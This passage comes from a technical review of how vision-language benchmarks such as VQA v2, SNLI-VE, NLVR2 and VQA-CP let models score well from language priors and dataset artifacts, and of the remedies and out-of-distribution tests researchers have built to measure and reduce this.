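Balanced training also made models more responsive to the photo. HieCoAtt, another model in the experiment, gave the same answer to both photos in 59.9% of complementary pairs after training on the original data, compared with 49.4% after training on balanced data. The share of pairs in which it got both photos right rose from 13.5% to 17.7%.

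The top four entries in the 2016 VQA challenge, which used the first version of the dataset, were within 0.15 points of each other on yes/no questions but up to 7.03 points apart on "other" questions. Goyal and colleagues suspected that language priors had given very different models nearly the same yes/no score, hiding real differences between them.

### Where the clues in SNLI-VE come from

The clues in SNLI-VE come from the habits of the people who wrote its sentences for SNLI. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on SNLI hypotheses without their captions. The classifier, fastText, uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a sentence. It labelled 67.0% of the test sentences correctly, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

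To find the clues, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

This is zero when a word occurs with a label as often as chance predicts, and positive when it occurs more often. They added 100 to every count to keep very rare words from dominating the list.

Writers who needed a true sentence tended to generalise the caption, turning "dog" into "animal", "guitar" into "instrument" and exact numbers into "some" or "at least". For a sentence that might be true, they added a detail the caption lacked, such as "tall", "sad" or a reason for the action. For a false one, they used words like "nobody" and "never", or said that the person was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. The word "cat" is also a sign of a false sentence, probably because so many of the original photos show dogs.

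SNLI's instructions probably encouraged some of this. They gave the example caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as a true sentence and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be true. The true sentence drops the number and replaces "dogs" with "animals", and the other adds a purpose.

Sentence length is also a clue to the label. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Writers seem to have produced some entailments by deleting words from the caption, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their caption, compared with 0.2% of the others.

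No single word explains much of the 67%, since each of the five words most typical of contradiction occurs in at most 3.2% of contradictory sentences. But some word combinations almost always go with one label. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists patterns that appear at least 500 times in SNLI's training data, one of which, "A human", goes with a single label 96.4% of the time. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were the strongest signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model.

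The published text-only score of 66.7% on SNLI-VE is a lower bound on what a model can guess, because a better model finds more clues in the text. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a word-counting classifier got 64% on SNLI hypotheses and a fine-tuned BERT got 72%. EVE, which uses the photos, got 71.2% on SNLI-VE. The test items differ, but the sentences come from the same collection, so EVE may have had no lead over the best text-only model available when it came out.

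Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether models that do receive the caption depend on the clues. They divided SNLI's test set into "easy" items, which fastText got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three models, DIIN, scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The drop fits that conclusion, but a model that only guessed as fastText does would have scored zero on the hard items, so DIIN clearly used the caption as well.

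Deleting the easy items would not give a clean dataset. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave mostly neutral and entailed sentences with that word, so it would become a clue to those labels instead. Some easy items also test real inference, such as from "dog" to "animal".

Two other models that Xie and colleagues tested gained little from the photos. One captioned each photo and compared the caption with the hypothesis, and it scored 67.7%. The other, a relational network, scored 67.6%, although that design had done very well on CLEVR's computer-generated images. Both scores are within a point of the hypothesis-only baseline. About 18 sentences share each photo, so the test examples aren't independent and a gap this small may not be a real difference.

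### Photo pairs in NLVR2 that keep the same label

NLVR2's sentence writers chose which photo pairs their sentence would be true of, so the photos alone could help predict the label. Suhr and Artzi could check this because most sets of photos went to two writers, so many pairs occur more than once in the training data. If writers chose at random, two occurrences of the same pair would have the same label half the time.

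| Times a pair occurs | Number of pairs | Expected with one label throughout | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33,866 | 16,933 (50%) | 21,267 (62.8%) |
| 3 | 345 | 86.3 (25%) | 128 (37.1%) |
| 4 | 377 | 47.1 (12.5%) | 103 (27.3%) |

For the 345 pairs that occur three times, Suhr and Artzi give the number expected to have the same label all three times as 43 in their text and 86.3 in their table. The table is right, because three random labels are all "true" with probability 1/8 and all "false" with probability 1/8, so a quarter of the pairs should have the same label throughout. The figure of 43 includes only one of these outcomes. The observed number, 128, is therefore about one and a half times the expected number, not three times.

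The excess among pairs that occur twice is about 47 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. If every pair leaned equally strongly towards one label, a lean of about three to one would produce this excess, because the two labels would match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. A model that could predict each pair's more likely label would then be right about 75% of the time on those pairs.

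A model may not be able to learn this bias. Suhr and Artzi suggest that writers preferred the two pairs that most resembled each other, because a sentence true of both was easier to write. If so, a pair would stand out only in comparison with the other three pairs in its set, and a model tested on NLVR2 cannot make that comparison because it receives one pair at a time.

They also calculated a worst case for the development set, in which a model ignores the sentence, always gives each image pair's most frequent label, and scores 83.53%. This is very generous, because the model effectively knows the labels it is tested on. It correctly labels the 1,120 items whose pair occurs only once and the 3,562 items whose pair always has the same label. It gets half of the remaining 2,300 items right, because their pairs occur once with each label. BEiT-3 scored higher than even this worst case, with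 92.6% on Test-P.

Suhr and Artzi call those 2,300 items the balanced subset, and a model that ignores the sentence can score only 50% on it. They built matching subsets for Test-P and Test-U and tested two models from 2019.

| Model | Test set | All items | Balanced subset | Same-label subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | Development | 67.4 | 66.0 | 69.1 |
| VisualBERT | Test-P | 67.0 | 65.7 | 68.6 |
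| VisualBERT | Test-U | 67.3 | 67.3 | 68.2 |
| LXMERT | Development | 74.9 | 74.0 | 76.4 |
| LXMERT | Test-P | 74.5 | 73.1 | 76.0 |
| LXMERT | Test-U | 76.2 | 76.6 | 76.5 |

Neither model lost more than 1.4 points on the balanced items. On 2,300 items, a score of 74% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so sampling error could explain much of the loss. Shevchenko, Teney and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning over Vision and Language*, retrained LXMERT and got a similar result on Test-P, with 71.31% overall, 70.34% on the balanced subset and 72.45% on the same-label subset. The photos contain a bias, but it made little difference to these models' scores. Both studies predate BEiT-3 and most other high-scoring models on NLVR2.

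### Taking the interaction out of a trained model

Blind baselines require training a separate model, which may not behave like the one in question. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, developed a test for an already trained model. It compares the model's normal predictions with the closest predictions possible if text and image each contributed to the score separately.

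Let f(t, v) be the score the model gives to an answer for text t and image v. The test replaces it with

f̂(t, v) = mean of f(t, ·) over all images + mean of f(·, v) over all texts − mean of f over all pairs

Suppose there are two photos, one of a black cat and one of a white cat, and two questions, "Is the cat black?" and "Is the cat white?" The model gives "yes" a score of 1 when that is the correct answer and 0 when it is not. Each question then averages 0.5 over the two photos, each photo averages 0.5 over the two questions, and the overall mean is 0.5. Because the original scores depended entirely on the combination of photo and question, the new score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 for all four pairs and no longer distinguishes a correct "yes" from an incorrect one.

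The calculation needs the model's score for every text with every image, including mismatched pairs. For 500 items that means 250,000 runs, so Hessel and Lee used 15 random samples of 500 for VQA v2. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3 to 40.5, close to the question-only model's 44.26. A constant answer would have scored 23.4. The 30-point loss is direct evidence that LXMERT combined its inputs.

Hessel and Lee tested seven tasks built from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit posts, such as judging a post's sentiment, using datasets that had not been balanced. On six of the tasks, unlike on the balanced datasets, removing the interactions between text and image barely lowered performance. In one Twitter sentiment task, the best model scored 80.9% and a simple linear model 76.1%, a gain that would normally count as evidence of better reasoning across text and image. Without interactions the best model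 still scored 80.7%, so almost the whole gain must have come from better use of the text and the image separately.

LXMERT's result on VQA v2 does not show how well it combined the image and the text. A model that answers "skis" whenever a question mentions riding and the photo contains snow is combining its inputs, but it will be wrong when the photo shows someone riding a snowmobile. Hessel and Lee also stress that the test result applies to one trained model on one dataset, and they did not run the test on NLVR2 or SNLI-VE.

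### Llama 3.2 with cropped and black images

Pitta and colleagues tested a general model on SNLI-VE's task without the image. They were partly responding to CLOSE, a model trained on SNLI's captions instead of photos, which did about as well on SNLI-VE as a version trained on images. They took this as a hint that the task may not need much visual information. But CLOSE's developers tested it on SNLI-VE's photos, so its result is better evidence of how well training on text carries over to images.

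The 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision was tested on the 14,740 test items of e-SNLI-VE, whose corrected labels are less evenly spread than the originals. Always answering "contradiction" would score 38.8%. The first test gave the model no training examples and used all six possible orders of the three labels in the prompt. Its accuracy averaged 41.0%, and it gave the same answer under all six orders for fewer than half of the items. It chose "entailment" 82.7% of the time when that label came last in the list, and 57.1% of the time when "neutral" came last.

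Pitta and colleagues then cropped the photos at random or replaced them with black images.

| Image | Accuracy, "neutral" last (%) | Accuracy, "entailment" last (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photo | 44.5 | 41.3 |
| Random crop | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Black image | 36.0 | 36.9 |

They concluded from the small losses that Llama made only limited use of the photos. That is true of the prompted model, but its score had little room to fall, since even with the full photos it was only 3 to 6 points above a constant answer. The experiment therefore mostly describes a model that could barely do the task.

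Llama chose entailment for at least 84% of the black images. When given a black image and the hypothesis "2 basketball players", it chose entailment, and its explanation described two people in basketball jerseys. Pitta and colleagues also compared Llama's explanations with human ones using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The explanations for black images scored about 0.87, as high as those for real photos, so a high BERTScore is not evidence that a model has used the image.

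Three worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 48.7% in the best arrangement, but six lowered it to 36.5% at best. With six examples, the model answered "neutral" at least 70% of the time. Each figure comes from a single run.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 83.3%, with "neutral" still the hardest label. Pitta and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned model on black images or fine-tune a version without photos. Either experiment would have helped show how much of the 83.3% came from wording clues that SNLI's writers left in the hypotheses. The published hypothesis-only score of 66.7% suggests that these clues alone would not be enough to reach 83.3%, but a fine-tuned Llama could probably use them better than the small network that produced that score.

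### No-image checks on newer benchmarks

Researchers now run similar checks on the benchmarks that have replaced VQA v2 for general models. In Yuan, Ruan and colleagues' *MMGist* (2026), five recent models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks without the images, eight times each. They got 66.7% right on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers university subjects.

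These models were not trained on the benchmark's examples, unlike the blind baselines for VQA v2 and SNLI-VE. They could guess because the question or its answer options revealed the answer, or because they had already learned the relevant fact. Such guessing improves as models learn more about the world, so a current model may score far higher without the image than models did a few years ago.

Yuan and colleagues removed yes/no questions that the five models answered correctly more than 80% of the time without the image, and other questions that they answered correctly more than 50% of the time. This removed 9,465 items, or 40.7%. They then removed items that nearly all models got right and items with faulty answers or scoring, which left 7,262. Across 27 models, the average score fell by 20.3%, but the ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the old and new rankings.

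Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) found much lower scores without images in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*. They took 540 images from 21 benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each, some by rewriting the original question and the hardest from the image alone. Without the images, six open-weight models scored between 1% and 9%. On the original questions, they scored 5% to 9% without the images and 40% to 69% with them.

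Yuan and colleagues also tested some of the source benchmarks, including AI2D, so the contrast is partly due to method. Singla and colleagues ran the no-image check on smaller models, not the commercial ones. A low score without images also does not measure how well a model reads images when it has them. Phi-4 Multimodal scored only 10.0% on the hardest questions with the images.

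## Tests that change how often each answer occurs

Researchers can test how far a model with both inputs relies on guessing, which a blind baseline does not show, by changing how often each answer occurs. If "yes" is the usual answer to some kind of question in training but is rare in the test, a model that relies on the usual answer will score badly, while a model that gets the answer from the photo should lose little. This is an out-of-distribution test, meaning that its statistics deliberately differ from those of the training data.

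*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known test of this kind, VQA-CP ("changing priors"), made by rearranging VQA v2.

### How VQA-CP moves the answers

The answers to the official test questions are hidden, so Agrawal and colleagues pooled VQA v2's training and validation questions. They grouped questions that opened with the same words and had the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong together if both answers are "white", but if the dog is black, its question goes into another group.

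A program then assigned each group as a whole to the new training set or the new test set. It added groups to the test set one at a time, and after each one it added to the training set the unassigned group that covered the most words found so far only in the test set. It stopped when the test set had about a third of the questions. As a result, 99% of the words in the test questions also occur in training questions, so a model rarely fails because a word was missing from its training questions.

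VQA-CP's training set has about 438,000 questions and its test set about 220,000. The most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test. Agrawal and colleagues did not try to make the photos differ between the two sets. Of the 123,287 photos in the pooled data, about 121,000 appear in training and 98,000 in the test, so nearly every test photo also appears in training with other questions. VQA-CP therefore tests how a model handles unfamiliar answer frequencies in mostly familiar scenes.

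The rearrangement also undoes much of VQA v2's balancing. The two items in a complementary pair have different answers, so they belong to different groups, and one can end up in the training set and the other in the test set.

### What a guesser scores

Suppose the answer to one type of question is "yes" 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. The table compares four ways of guessing without the photo and one model that reads the photo correctly 75% of the time and ignores how often each answer occurs.

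| Strategy | Accuracy with training frequencies (%) | Accuracy with reversed frequencies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 90 | 10 |
| Guess "yes" 90% of the time | 82 | 18 |
| Guess "yes" 10% of the time | 18 | 82 |
| Always "no" | 10 | 90 |
| Read the photo only | 75 | 75 |

A model that combines the photo with the training frequencies does no better here than one that always answers "yes". Even when the photo favors "no" by three to one, the training frequencies favor "yes" by nine to one, so the model should still answer "yes". This policy is the best one on ordinary data but does very badly on the reversed test.

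A remedy that stops the model from relying on training frequencies would raise its score on the reversed test from 10% to 75%. One that makes it avoid the most common training answer would raise the score to 90%, although the model would then not use the photo at all. The reversed test alone would therefore rank the worse remedy higher.

### How far the models fell

Agrawal and colleagues trained existing models on VQA v2 and on VQA-CP, and tested each version on the matching test questions.

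| Model | VQA v2 validation | VQA-CP test | VQA-CP test, yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 19.36 |
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 | 35.09 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 | 38.35 |
| NMN | 51.62 | 27.47 | 38.94 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 41.01 |

SAN (stacked attention networks) uses the question to pick out relevant parts of the photo, and NMN (neural module networks) assembles a network to suit the question's structure. The accuracy of MCB (multimodal compact bilinear pooling) fell by 23 points when the test changed how often each answer occurs.

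The yes/no scores are the strongest evidence that these models were guessing. A model that merely failed to understand the photos would score about 50 on these questions, the same as a coin toss. Every model in the table scored lower, so they must have favoured the answer that had been common in training. MCB lost much less on questions with other kinds of answer, where it fell from 51.76 to 40.57.

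### Remedies and their gains

The low scores prompted many attempts to stop models from learning language priors. Agrawal and colleagues' own model, GVQA, rebuilds SAN with one part that recognises things in the photo and another that predicts the type of answer, such as a colour. The first part never receives the question's opening words. GVQA scored 31.30 on VQA-CP against SAN's 24.96, but almost four points less than SAN on VQA v2.

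A more popular remedy is to train the main model alongside a question-only branch, a small model that guesses the answer from the question alone. In RUBi, by Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), this branch outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and RUBi multiplies the main model's scores by these numbers before calculating the training error. For "What color is the banana?", the branch favours "yellow". In the paper's illustration, if the banana is yellow, the multiplication lowers the error from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main model learns little from the example. If the banana is green, the error rises from 0.69 to 1.20, and the model learns more. The researchers remove the branch after training.

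RUBi raised its base model's VQA-CP score, averaged over five seeds, from 38.46 to 47.11, but lowered its VQA v2 validation score from 63.10 to 61.16. The VQA-CP score rose by almost 26 points on yes/no questions and by more than 7 on number questions, and stayed at 43.2 on all other questions.

Learned-Mixin, from Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, also trains the main model together with a guesser, which receives only the question type. If p is the main model's probabilities for the answers and b the guesser's, training uses

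p̂ = softmax(log p + g · log b)

where softmax turns the sums into probabilities that add up to one, and g is a weight that the model learns to set for each question. With g at 1, the formula multiplies the two sets of probabilities. With g at 0, it leaves the guesser out. In training, the model gave the guesser a weight of 5.61 on "How many animals?", where the answer was the usual "2", and 0.17 on "How many birds?", where it was 17.

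Multiplication without the learned weight raised Up-Down's VQA-CP score only from 39.18 to 39.93. Learned-Mixin raised it to 48.69, and adding a penalty that keeps the model from ignoring the guesser raised it to about 52.

Clark and colleagues also found that the simple version can overcorrect. They planted an artificial clue in a textual entailment dataset with three labels, then examined cases where the clue was random. A model unaffected by the clue would have given the label the clue suggested an average probability of 33%. The model trained by simple multiplication gave that label 22.5%, which means it had learned to favor the other labels. Learned-Mixin did not have this problem and gave the label 34.5%.

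### Attention maps, real and random

Another family of remedies trains the model to rely on the parts of the photo that people use. In an earlier project, people sharpened regions of blurred photos until they could answer the question. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used the resulting maps, which cover about 6% of the VQA data. Their method, HINT, ranks the regions of a photo by how much each one influences the model's score for the right answer, and penalises every pair that the model ranks differently from people. It raised Up-Down's VQA-CP score by about 7 points, to 46.73.

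*Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) added a penalty for wrong answers that depend on the important region. The method, SCR, scored 49.1 with the same human maps, 49.5 with people's written explanations, and 48.5 with only the objects named in the question and answer as a guide, so human annotation added at most one point.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether the guidance had to be correct. They trained HINT with the human maps and SCR with people's written explanations. They then retrained both with reversed guidance, which marked the least important regions as the most important, and again with random numbers. Each VQA-CP score is an average over five runs.

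| Guide to the important regions | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (Up-Down alone) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Human maps (HINT) or explanations (SCR) | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Reversed guidance | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random numbers, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random numbers, new in each pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between the kinds of guidance were not statistically significant, so the gain of eight or nine points did not come from directing the model to the right part of the image. All versions did worse than plain Up-Down on the training questions, and Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training made the models unlearn how often each answer occurred in training. To check this, they trained Up-Down with an added penalty that pushed its scores for all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. This version used no guidance and scored 48.9.

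The human guidance had a small effect on which image regions the models relied on. The most influential region was one of the three most relevant ones in 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. Both figures were higher than for the same methods trained with wrong guidance.

Better guidance might still help despite this result. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that earlier experiments trained and tested on many questions for which the model's description of the photo lacked the relevant object. On GQA, another question-answering dataset, the usual method, matching objects by location, marked 5.4 objects per training question as relevant, while matching by meaning marked 2.6. More than half of the objects the usual method marked were therefore irrelevant, even before anyone reversed or randomised the guidance.

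### Three faults in how researchers used VQA-CP

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found that most gains on VQA-CP depended on knowing how the test was built. They identified three faults in common practice.

Most methods exploited the link between a question's opening words and its answer, which is the link that VQA-CP changes. Some took the question type as an input, as Learned-Mixin's guesser does. Within a question type, answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in the training set, so a method could gain simply by avoiding common training answers. Avoiding them would not help with another kind of shortcut, such as one in the photos.

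Researchers also chose settings on the test set, because VQA-CP has no validation set. Clark and colleagues acknowledged doing this for their extra penalty. Such adaptive overfitting is far more serious than keeping the luckiest of several equally good models, which would add less than 0.2 points on 220,000 questions even after hundreds of attempts. On VQA-CP, the settings that suit the test differ systematically from those that suit the training data, so tuning on the test can lead a model to guess answers that were rare in training.

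Finally, researchers checked performance on ordinary data by training a second copy of the model on VQA v2, so the model that scored well on VQA-CP was never tested on ordinary questions. The answers in VQA v2 are more evenly spread, so a method that inverts answer frequencies does little harm there.

Teney and colleagues built deliberately useless methods to show how much these faults matter. One picks answers at random in proportion to their training frequency for the question type, and another in proportion to the inverse of that frequency. A third takes a trained Up-Down model and discards its top-scoring answer. A fourth, more like the published remedies, also trains Up-Down on questions paired with random photos and penalises high scores for the right answer on those pairs. They held out 8,000 of the VQA-CP training questions to test the same trained model on answer frequencies like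 those in training.

| Method | Held-back training questions | VQA-CP test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 validation, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 31.98 |
| Random guesses, inverted | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 27.52 |
| Up-Down | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 59.93 |
| Up-Down, first choice forbidden | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 31.84 |
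| Up-Down, random-photo penalty | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 57.24 |
| RUBi | – | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 | 61.16 |
| Learned-Mixin, extra penalty | – | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 | 56.35 |

Guessing answers from inverted answer frequencies, without looking at the photo, beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. Preventing the Up-Down model from giving its first-choice answer almost doubled its yes/no score.

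The random-photo penalty had the highest overall score, 55.37, but it lowered Up-Down's score on the held-back questions by more than 10 points. The usual check, retraining on VQA v2, showed a drop of less than 3 points, so it missed most of the loss.

Judging by the scores in the table, about 29% of the VQA-CP test questions are yes/no, 15% are about numbers and 56% are of other kinds. Teney and colleagues note that a simple classifier can tell these types apart more than 99% of the time. A system could therefore use an ordinary Up-Down model for the "other" questions and inverted guessing for the rest. It would score about 56, more than any method in the table and about 17 points above Up-Down alone, without using the photos any better than Up-Down does.

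### What a gain shows when the construction is known

Teney and colleagues still considered VQA-CP useful but recommended using it differently. They advised testing one trained model, with one set of settings, on both the VQA-CP test and 8,000 held-back training questions. They suggested concentrating on "other" questions, which have so many possible answers that inverted guessing scores almost nothing. They also recommended tuning the older method as carefully as the new one, averaging small gains over several seeds, and checking that a penalty's effect grows with its strength.

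The gains are smaller by these standards. When trained and tested on "other" questions alone, Up-Down scored 47.95 with the random-photo penalty and 45.96 without it, but the penalty lowered its score on the held-back questions by 2.25 points. The 2-point gain is slightly overstated, because Teney and colleagues followed the common practice of reporting the stage of training with the best test score. Two of the group's earlier methods did better. "Unshuffling" gained 4.73 points on the test and lost 0.76 on held-back questions, and "gradient supervision" gained about 1.4 on both.

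A model that improves on both sets has not simply replaced one pattern of answer frequencies with another. Gradient supervision's small gain is therefore better evidence of progress than RUBi's 8.65 points, nearly all of which came from yes/no and number questions. The total VQA-CP score doesn't show whether a model uses the photo or has only learned to avoid the usual answer. In an example from Cadene and colleagues, the usual answer to "Is this person skiing?" is "yes" in training and "no" in the test, and RUBi answered "no" 80% of the time. They suggested that RUBi had detected that skis were missing, but a model that merely avoided "yes" would also answer "no".

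Researchers continued to propose methods that set training penalties from the answer counts for each question type. In *Loss re-scaling VQA*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2020) gave rare answers more weight in training and common ones less, and acknowledged that gains on VQA-CP might come from overfitting to the rearranged data. *AdaVQA* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2021) uses the same counts to decide how strictly the model must separate each answer from the others, and it gained about 15 points on average over three base models. Because VQA-CP reverses exactly the information in these counts, a gain of that size is weak evidence of how the models use photos.

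### Rare answers and counterexamples

Later tests keep the training data unchanged and score a selected subset of the ordinary test questions separately. A method then cannot exploit a reversal in answer frequencies between training and test, and researchers can test the same model on both common and unusual cases.

In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (2020), Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues made GQA-OOD from GQA, whose questions a program generates from detailed annotations of real photos. They grouped the questions by type and subject, since "red" is a common colour for a rose and a rare one for a violet. They kept only groups whose answers were unevenly distributed, and counted an answer as rare if it occurred at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group.

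Up-Down scored 49.1% on frequent answers and 42.1% on rare ones, and LXMERT scored 57.7% and 49.8%. The test has only 1,063 questions with rare answers, so a lead of one or two points on those questions could be due to chance.

The gap seems to come largely from poor recognition. Kervadec and colleagues also trained a model that received GQA's own list of the objects in each photo instead of a detector's output, and its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. This fits the 90% example, where the training frequencies outweigh the evidence from the photo only because that evidence is weak.

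RUBi lowered Up-Down's accuracy on rare answers from 42.1% to 35.7%, and Learned-Mixin lowered it to 32.2%. Both also lowered accuracy on frequent answers. When Kervadec and colleagues kept RUBi's question-only branch during testing, accuracy on rare answers returned to 42.1%, so removing what that branch had learned did not help even on rare answers.

Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, looked for shortcuts that combine words with objects. They listed the question's words, the detected objects and the answer for every VQA v2 training example, then used a program to find combinations that often occurred with one answer. The answer is "tennis" in 98% of the 667 training examples where the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photo contains a racket. This pattern gives the wrong answer to "What sport field is in the background?" when the field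 behind the tennis players is for soccer.

The search found about 1.12 million rules, and about 90% of them combined words in the question with objects in the image. A question-only baseline cannot use these combined rules, and neither VQA v2's balancing nor VQA-CP targets them. Dancette and colleagues then collected the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer, and named this test VQA-CE, for "counterexamples".

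Up-Down scored 63.52 on all validation questions but 33.91 on the counterexamples. Part of that drop is probably because the counterexamples are harder, since they tend to have unusual wording or answers. Comparing models on the same counterexamples is therefore more informative than the drop itself.

| Up-Down with | VQA-CP test | GQA-OOD, rare answers (%) | VQA-CE counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
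| No remedy | 39.74 | 42.1 | 33.91 |
| RUBi | 44.23 | 35.7 | 32.25 |
| Learned-Mixin | 52.05 | 32.2 | 34.26 |
| Random-photo penalty | 55.37 | – | 34.41 |

(Learned-Mixin includes the extra penalty except on GQA-OOD, where it worked better without it.)

The random-photo penalty raises the score by almost 16 points on VQA-CP but by only half a point on the counterexamples. No remedy that Dancette and colleagues tested gained more than half a point on the counterexamples.

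The counterexamples also help in judging ordinary gains on VQA v2. BLOCK, a 2019 model with a more elaborate way of combining question and photo, beat Up-Down by 0.37 points on all validation questions. It scored 0.96 points higher where at least one rule gives the right answer, but 1.00 point lower on the counterexamples. ViLBERT, a pretrained model, beat Up-Down by 4.25 points overall and by 5.33 on the counterexamples. Its gain was larger where the rules fail, so better use of those rules cannot explain it.

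## Tests with paired, edited or adversarial examples

Dancette and colleagues picked their counterexamples from existing questions. Other researchers have tested whether a model still answers correctly after a small change to the photo or the text. A model that relies on the photo should change its answer when the relevant part of the photo changes, and keep it when only the wording of the question changes. In the most demanding tests, people question a model until it gives a wrong answer.

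### Pairs of photos in VQA v2

VQA v2's complementary pairs allow this kind of test. Even after training on balanced data, the 2016 model HieCoAtt answered correctly for both photos in only 17.7% of the pairs that Goyal and colleagues tested, and gave the same answer for both in 49.4%.

HieCoAtt's VQA accuracy on the balanced validation questions was 54.57%. If its errors on the two photos had been independent, it would have got both right in roughly 30% of pairs. It fell short of that because it often gave the same answer for both photos. A model that always repeats its answer can reach 50% accuracy on single photos without getting both right in any pair. HieCoAtt changed its answer in 50.6% of pairs, and got both photos right in at most about a third of those.

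Some of the repeated answers may come from poor vision rather than guessing. HieCoAtt used image features from VGGNet, the same network that Goyal and colleagues had used to find similar photos, so its features for the two photos in a pair were very similar. Later models with other image encoders don't have this particular problem.

The validation answers are public, so any team could report accuracy on pairs alongside VQA accuracy. The standard score counts each photo separately, so a model can gain a point on it without getting more pairs right.

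### Consistency on NLVR2

A sentence counts towards a model's consistency on NLVR2 only if the model labels every one of its photo pairs correctly. Sentences in the test sets have about 3.5 photo pairs each, so a model with accuracy a and independent errors would have a consistency of about a^3.5. That is 37% for an accuracy of 75%, and 69% for an accuracy of 90%. (The exact values are slightly higher because some sentences have fewer pairs than others.)

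The table compares this estimate with reported figures. Suhr and colleagues reported the figures in the first four rows, and Tan and Bansal, who developed LXMERT, reported those for LXMERT.

| Model | Test set | Accuracy (%) | Consistency if errors were independent (%) | Reported consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "true" | Test-P | 51.1 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Photos only | Test-P | 51.9 | 10 | 7.4 |
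| MAC, a reasoning network | Test-P | 51.4 | 10 | 11.4 |
| MaxEnt, the best baseline | Test-P | 54.8 | 12 | 11.5 |
| LXMERT | Test-U | 76.2 | 39 | 42.1 |

Always answering "true" gives a consistency far below the estimate based on accuracy alone, because nearly every sentence appears with both labels and one answer can't be right for both. LXMERT's consistency of 42% is slightly above the estimate, which means that its errors cluster a little in particular sentences. Because the two figures are close, the 42% adds little evidence, beyond the accuracy itself, that LXMERT did not really understand the sentences.

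The rise in consistency from MaxEnt's 12% to LXMERT's 42% mostly reflects the 21-point gain in accuracy. Consistency would be more informative for comparing two models with equal accuracy, since the one with lower consistency would be relying more on the sentence alone. At BEiT-3's accuracy of 92.6%, the estimated consistency is about 76%, so a model at that level would still make at least one mistake on about one sentence in four.

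### Small edits by experts

NLVR2's photo pairs come from one search but can differ in many ways. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made smaller changes to test items from ten datasets, editing each just enough to change the right answer in most cases. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

For NLVR2, five annotators made just under 1,000 edited items from 479 originals. Some edits changed the sentence, for example from "at least one dog" to "exactly one dog" or "at least one cat", or from "twice the number of dogs" to "three times the number of dogs". Others replaced one of the photos with a similar one from the web. If the sentence was true only when the left photo had more dogs, and the photos showed two dogs on the left and one on the right, the annotator might replace the right photo with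 one of two dogs. A text edit took about 30 seconds and a photo edit about two minutes.

LXMERT's accuracy fell from 76.4% on the original test items to 61.1% on the edited ones. Sampling error on 1,000 items is about 1.5 points, so chance can't explain the 15-point fall. But the model responded to many of the edits. If every edit had reversed the label and LXMERT had kept its original answers, it would have scored only 23.6%, the share of original items it got wrong.

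LXMERT got every item right, including the original, in 30.1% of the contrast sets. With an average of two edits per set, independent errors at these accuracies would give about 27%. The fall in accuracy is therefore the main finding, and it explains most of the low consistency.

The edited items could simply be harder. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four of the text datasets by answering items that other members of the team had edited. People's scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, and on three of the four datasets they fell much less than the models' scores did. The team did not repeat the check on NLVR2, where changing "twice" to "three times" can make the counting harder for people too. A photo from a new web search may also differ in style from the photos in the training data.

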